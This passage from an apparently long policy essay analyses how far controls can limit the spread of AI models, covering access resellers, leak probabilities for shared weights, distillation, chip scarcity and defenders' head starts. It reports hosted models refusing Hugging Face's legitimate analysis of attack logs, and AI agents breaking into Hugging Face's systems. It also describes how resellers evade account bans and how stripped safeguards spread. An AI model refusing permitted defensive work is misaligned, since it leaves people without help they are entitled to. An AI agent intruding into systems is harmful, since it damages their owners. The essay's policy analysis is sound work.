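But no American company or agency can easily make the two apps close resellers' accounts. In the spam trade, the money came from Western cardholders, and the Chinese banks had to follow Visa's rules to receive it. When a programmer in Shanghai pays a reseller in Hangzhou in yuan, the buyer, the seller and the payment company are all in China. Beijing could order the apps to close the accounts, but it has shown little interest in stopping its developers from using American models. The resellers' customers also would not have to learn an unfamiliar payment method,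 unlike those of the website-attack service.

Resellers also have to get access from the American provider, and some must pay for it with cards the provider accepts, through a network that American companies can influence. A provider could identify banks whose cards paid for unusually many accounts it later closed, and refuse or check new cards from those banks. This would work well only if resellers relied on a few card issuers, as spammers relied on a few banks, and there is no public count showing whether they do.

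Even a complete block on those cards would cut off only part of the supply. At the discounts Qian reports, a reseller usually collects $10 to $30 for $100 worth of use, so it cannot be paying full price for all of that use. It may rely on flat-rate subscriptions, free credits or fraud, or deliver a cheaper model than it advertises.

Resellers that serve customers outside China are more exposed, since many accept credit cards or PayPal. The card networks could act against them much as they did against sellers of counterfeit software. But those sellers were breaking the law, whereas a reseller may only be breaking its contract with the provider. An AI company that wanted the card networks to act would have to persuade them that a breach of contract was reason enough, and keep making test purchases as new resellers appeared.

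## How cheap copying changes what control can do

Every control in the earlier sections leaked, but some leaks mattered far more than others. Toshiba Machine's illegal sales gave the Soviet Union eight milling machines, while the volunteers who scanned a printed book to rebuild PGP made the program available to anyone with a computer. Six properties explain most of this difference: what another copy costs, how much quality a copy loses, whether one leak can supply everyone, whether the supplier can withdraw the item, how quickly it becomes outdated, and what else people need to use it.

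| Item | Cost of another copy | Loss of quality | Is one leak enough? | Can the supplier withdraw it? | How fast it ages | What else the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio broadcast | Nothing per extra listener | Noise from jamming | No, each programme has to get through | Yes, by going off the air | News ages within days | A short-wave set |
| Tapes | A blank tape and the playing time | Some with every copy | Yes, but copies spread slowly | No | Slowly | A player |
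| Machine tools | About the price of the first | None | No, each machine counts separately | Partly, by refusing parts and service | Over years | A factory and skilled staff |
| Encryption software | Almost nothing | None | Yes | No | Over years | An ordinary computer |
| Hosted use | Computing for every request | None directly, often some through resellers | No, an account works only until it closes | Yes, within hours | Over months | A working account |
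| Collected outputs | Almost nothing | None in the text, but a student model learns only part of the teacher's skill | Only for that set of outputs | Only future outputs | Over months | A capable student model and chips to train it |
| Open weights | Almost nothing | None unless compressed | Yes | No | Over months | Anything from a laptop to a data centre |

Open weights match encryption software in the first four properties and differ in the last two. Most of the disagreement about controlling open weights is about how much those two differences matter.

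### One leak among two hundred holders

Suppose a developer gives a model's weights to n organisations, and each has a probability p of leaking them within a year. Each keeps them safe with probability 1 − p. If the organisations' leaks are independent, all n keep them safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

probability of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 200 holders has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Over two years, it rises to 98 per cent. A plan to let licensed bodies in partner countries run American weights would create such holders.

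If smugglers divert 5 per cent of the machines, the buyer can do only as much work as those machines allow. A single leak of the weights, however, gives the recipient the whole model, which everyone else can then copy.

| Chance that each of 200 holders leaks | Machines lost on average, at one per holder | Chance that the weights leak |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% |

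Cutting diversion from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would be a major success for a customs service, but it would hardly help a developer with 200 licensees. The developer would reduce its risk more by having fewer licensees. With five, each with a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent.

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft researchers, makes the classic argument that some customers will always defeat the copy protection on a popular film or program, and that everyone else can then copy from them. The paper limits this argument to goods sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people and excludes military and industrial secrets. The argument therefore applies to published weights, but not to a closed model that only its developer and a few cloud companies hold.

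They also observed that if copies stay within isolated groups of friends, a leak does little harm and even weak protection works well. Leaked weights rarely stay within such groups for long, as the LLaMA leak showed.

Nobody has measured p for model weights. The nearest estimates come from David Robert Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which uses the same formula to work out how long large conspiracies could stay secret. It derives leak rates from three real secrets that came out. The rates range from about 4 in a million per person per year, for an American surveillance programme, to about 245 in a million, for a scandal over FBI forensics.

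If 200 organisations each gave 50 employees access to the weights, the chance of a leak within a year would be 4 per cent at the lower rate and 91 per cent at the higher rate. Even this range may be too narrow. All three secrets in the sample came out, so it leaves out secrets that people kept. People also have different reasons for exposing wrongdoing than for copying a file, and a hacker can steal weights without an insider's help.

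The assumption that holders leak independently matters just as much. Suppose all 200 holders use the same security software. In nine years out of ten it has no serious flaw and nobody leaks, but in the tenth a flaw gives each holder a 10 per cent chance of leaking. The average p is still 1 per cent, yet the chance of at least one leak in a given year falls from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent, because the leaks all come in the bad years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) also assumes independent leaks.

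A determined thief, such as a spy agency, raises the risk further because it will look for the weakest holder and, if it fails against one, can try the next. If one of the 200 holders has a 50 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is at least 50 per cent, however careful the others are.

### Access that has to be renewed

A company that uses a hosted model has no copy to leak, so it does not count towards n. Anthropic can let 150 organisations use Mythos Preview without giving any of them the weights. Anthropic's own copy could still leak, but that risk depends on its security, not on how many customers it has.

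*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that a host can also update a model's safeguards after release or discontinue the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a host can fix a flaw for all users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot make sure anyone installs the corrected version.

Hosted access also has to be renewed. If an excluded user's account lasts a days on average and it takes b days to replace, the user has access for this share of the time:

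a / (a + b)

Suppose, for illustration, that a reseller's account lasts 20 days before the provider detects it and takes 5 days to replace. The reseller then has access 80 per cent of the time. If the provider learns to detect these accounts after 5 days, that falls to 50 per cent. Better detection therefore reduces access even for people who first gained it long ago, whereas better security does nothing about weights that have already leaked. A reseller can reduce this effect by keeping spare accounts, but it has to keep replacing them.

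When a better model appears, the excluded user has to pay for it and get past the controls again. Someone with a copy of the weights can keep using the old model indefinitely, but gets the next one only if its developer publishes it or someone leaks it. A user who always needs the newest model therefore depends on repeated releases or leaks.

Collected outputs fall between hosted use and weights in how much a provider can control them. Suppose a rival plans to collect 10 million exchanges and loses all its accounts after 6 million. The provider has prevented 40 per cent of the collection, as if it had stopped the last machines in a shipment. But the rival keeps the 6 million exchanges and can copy them as easily as any other file.

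A developer with distilled data still doesn't have the teacher model, so it can't query that model about new problems, and its data become less valuable as frontier models improve. In East Germany, about half of any gain from stolen know-how faded within three years. Distilled data probably lose their value faster. Even a proof, which stays correct, gives a developer little advantage once other models can easily produce it.

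### Do weights follow encryption software?

Critics of controls on open weights often cite the encryption controls of the 1990s. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that export controls work reasonably well on hardware because it is physical and traceable, but failed on encryption because people could copy the code. On this view, a government can influence whether a developer publishes a model but can do very little afterwards.

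In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain and which controls on nuclear weapons could therefore rely on. They expect other countries to match any new AI capability within months, so a government trying to stop its spread would need more and more power, first over open weights and then over access to hosted models. They also consider such a system brittle, because a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it.

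The comparison with encryption holds for copying, but it may overstate how much the decision to release a model matters. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. But open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well. Judging by this test, withholding gpt-oss-120b would have kept little of this knowledge from anyone.

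The comparison with PGP is weakest on hardware. PGP ran on an ordinary computer, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3 (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). This difference disappears for small models, which run on laptops.

### How far scarce chips help

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, explains why chips could matter more than weights. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it do more computing on each task. If that becomes the main source of progress, someone who steals the weights still has to pay most of the cost of using them. Ord gives a rough rule:

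effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of computing per task

Someone with only a hundredth of the usual computing per task is two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) short, which by this rule is like using a model trained with about 25 times less computing (10^1.4). Ord warns against relying too heavily on such formulas, partly because extra computing helps much more with some tasks than with others. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, also predicts that the value of securing weights will fall, but only "somewhat".

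The cost to a single attacker may be trivial. Commey cites estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of the cost of using a model for 100 million tokens of work on a simulated network attack. At advertised prices, this came to about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures exclude the attacker's own labour, and actual computing costs may differ, but anyone who can find a host could afford these amounts.

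Chip scarcity hinders large users much more than small ones. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner considers chip export controls useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but far more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

But large users may become harder to spot. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that newer model designs make large-scale use look more like routine computing, and that many small sites can together do the work of one big data centre.

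A leaky control may also be worth having because it makes misuse harder. Commey argues that safeguards on an open-weight model can deter casual misuse even though an expert can remove them. But once an expert has removed them and published the altered model, a casual user only needs to find and download it, a problem Biddle and colleagues call "break once, break everywhere". Repositories can make altered models harder to find and download by removing them.

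### Whom a delay holds back

How quickly a model becomes outdated depends on what people want it for. Toner distinguishes controls on the frontier, which moves, from controls on a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. A rival developer that gets last year's model is still behind, but the novice doesn't need the newest model, and models capable enough to help him keep getting cheaper. Toner says that something that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

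She therefore opposes trying to contain a fixed capability indefinitely, but values the time before it spreads. She calls this time an "adaptation buffer", when hospitals, power companies and governments can prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access might help in the short run. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether anyone will use the time well and what governments would do to extend it.

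A delay can also hold back small defenders more than well-funded attackers. In a simple example using Commey's model, a well-funded attacker has an 86 per cent chance of finding a substitute for a withheld model within a year, while a small defender has a 39 per cent chance. Publishing the model would raise both chances to 100 per cent, a gain of 14 percentage points for the attacker and 61 for the defender. But withholding it also holds back casual attackers, who have almost no chance of finding a substitute and so would gain even more from publication.

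Safeguards on hosted models sometimes block defenders. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, its staff tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The models refused requests containing real attack code, apparently because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face finished the analysis with its own copy of GLM-5.2. Commey notes that this one case does not show how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work.

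Commey also compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was the best policy in 18 per cent of them. The share was 8 per cent with a narrower range of assumptions and 32 per cent with a wider one. The comparison helps show which facts matter, but it can't settle the dispute until someone measures them.

### A delay that matters and one that does not

Suppose a developer gives a browser maker early access to a hosted model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. The developer will open the model to everyone after six months. The browser maker needs two months on average to find and repair a serious flaw and get the update to users. Attackers need 5.5 months on average to obtain a comparable model elsewhere. Commey gives the probability that the repair comes first, before either the attackers have a substitute or the model is public:

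μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is one divided by the average repair time, λ is one divided by the attackers' average wait, and τ is the length of the early-access period, with all times in months. The result is 72 per cent. If everyone had received the model on the same day, the browser maker would have had no head start.

The 5.5 months is the midpoint of AISI's four-to-seven-month range in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. For most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI warned defenders they now have less time to prepare. The table compares the midpoint of each range for two defenders, the browser maker and a hospital group that takes a year to update its systems.

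| Average repair time | Attackers wait 8 months on average | Attackers wait 5.5 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 78% | 72% |
| 12 months | 29% | 25% |

Both defenders lose a few percentage points when the lag is shorter, but repairing faster makes a much bigger difference. Paying to help the hospital group update its systems would probably do more good than restricting access for another month or two.

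These percentages are only illustrative. AISI measured the time between comparable closed and open releases, not how long attackers take to get a model. Commey's formula also treats attackers' access as random and independent of the defender's progress, though one open release could give every attacker access on the same day. If that happened after exactly 5.5 months, the browser maker would have a 94 per cent chance of repairing in time, and the hospital group would have a 37 per cent chance.

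The lag also varies by task. British and American evaluators found that Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at developing working exploits but still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Defenders may therefore have longer to prepare for the most difficult attacks.

Suppose a security ministry wants to sort citizens' private messages by political content. It needs an adequate model, not the best one, and expects to use it for ten years. If controls delay it by six months, they prevent 5 per cent of that use. A browser maker can use such a delay to repair its software, but the people being watched have nothing comparable to repair, and few of them would know the system was coming.

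If a published model can already do the job, there is no delay. The ministry could keep using that model even if it were denied newer ones. A chip shortage could limit how many messages the ministry sorts, but a small model would need few chips.
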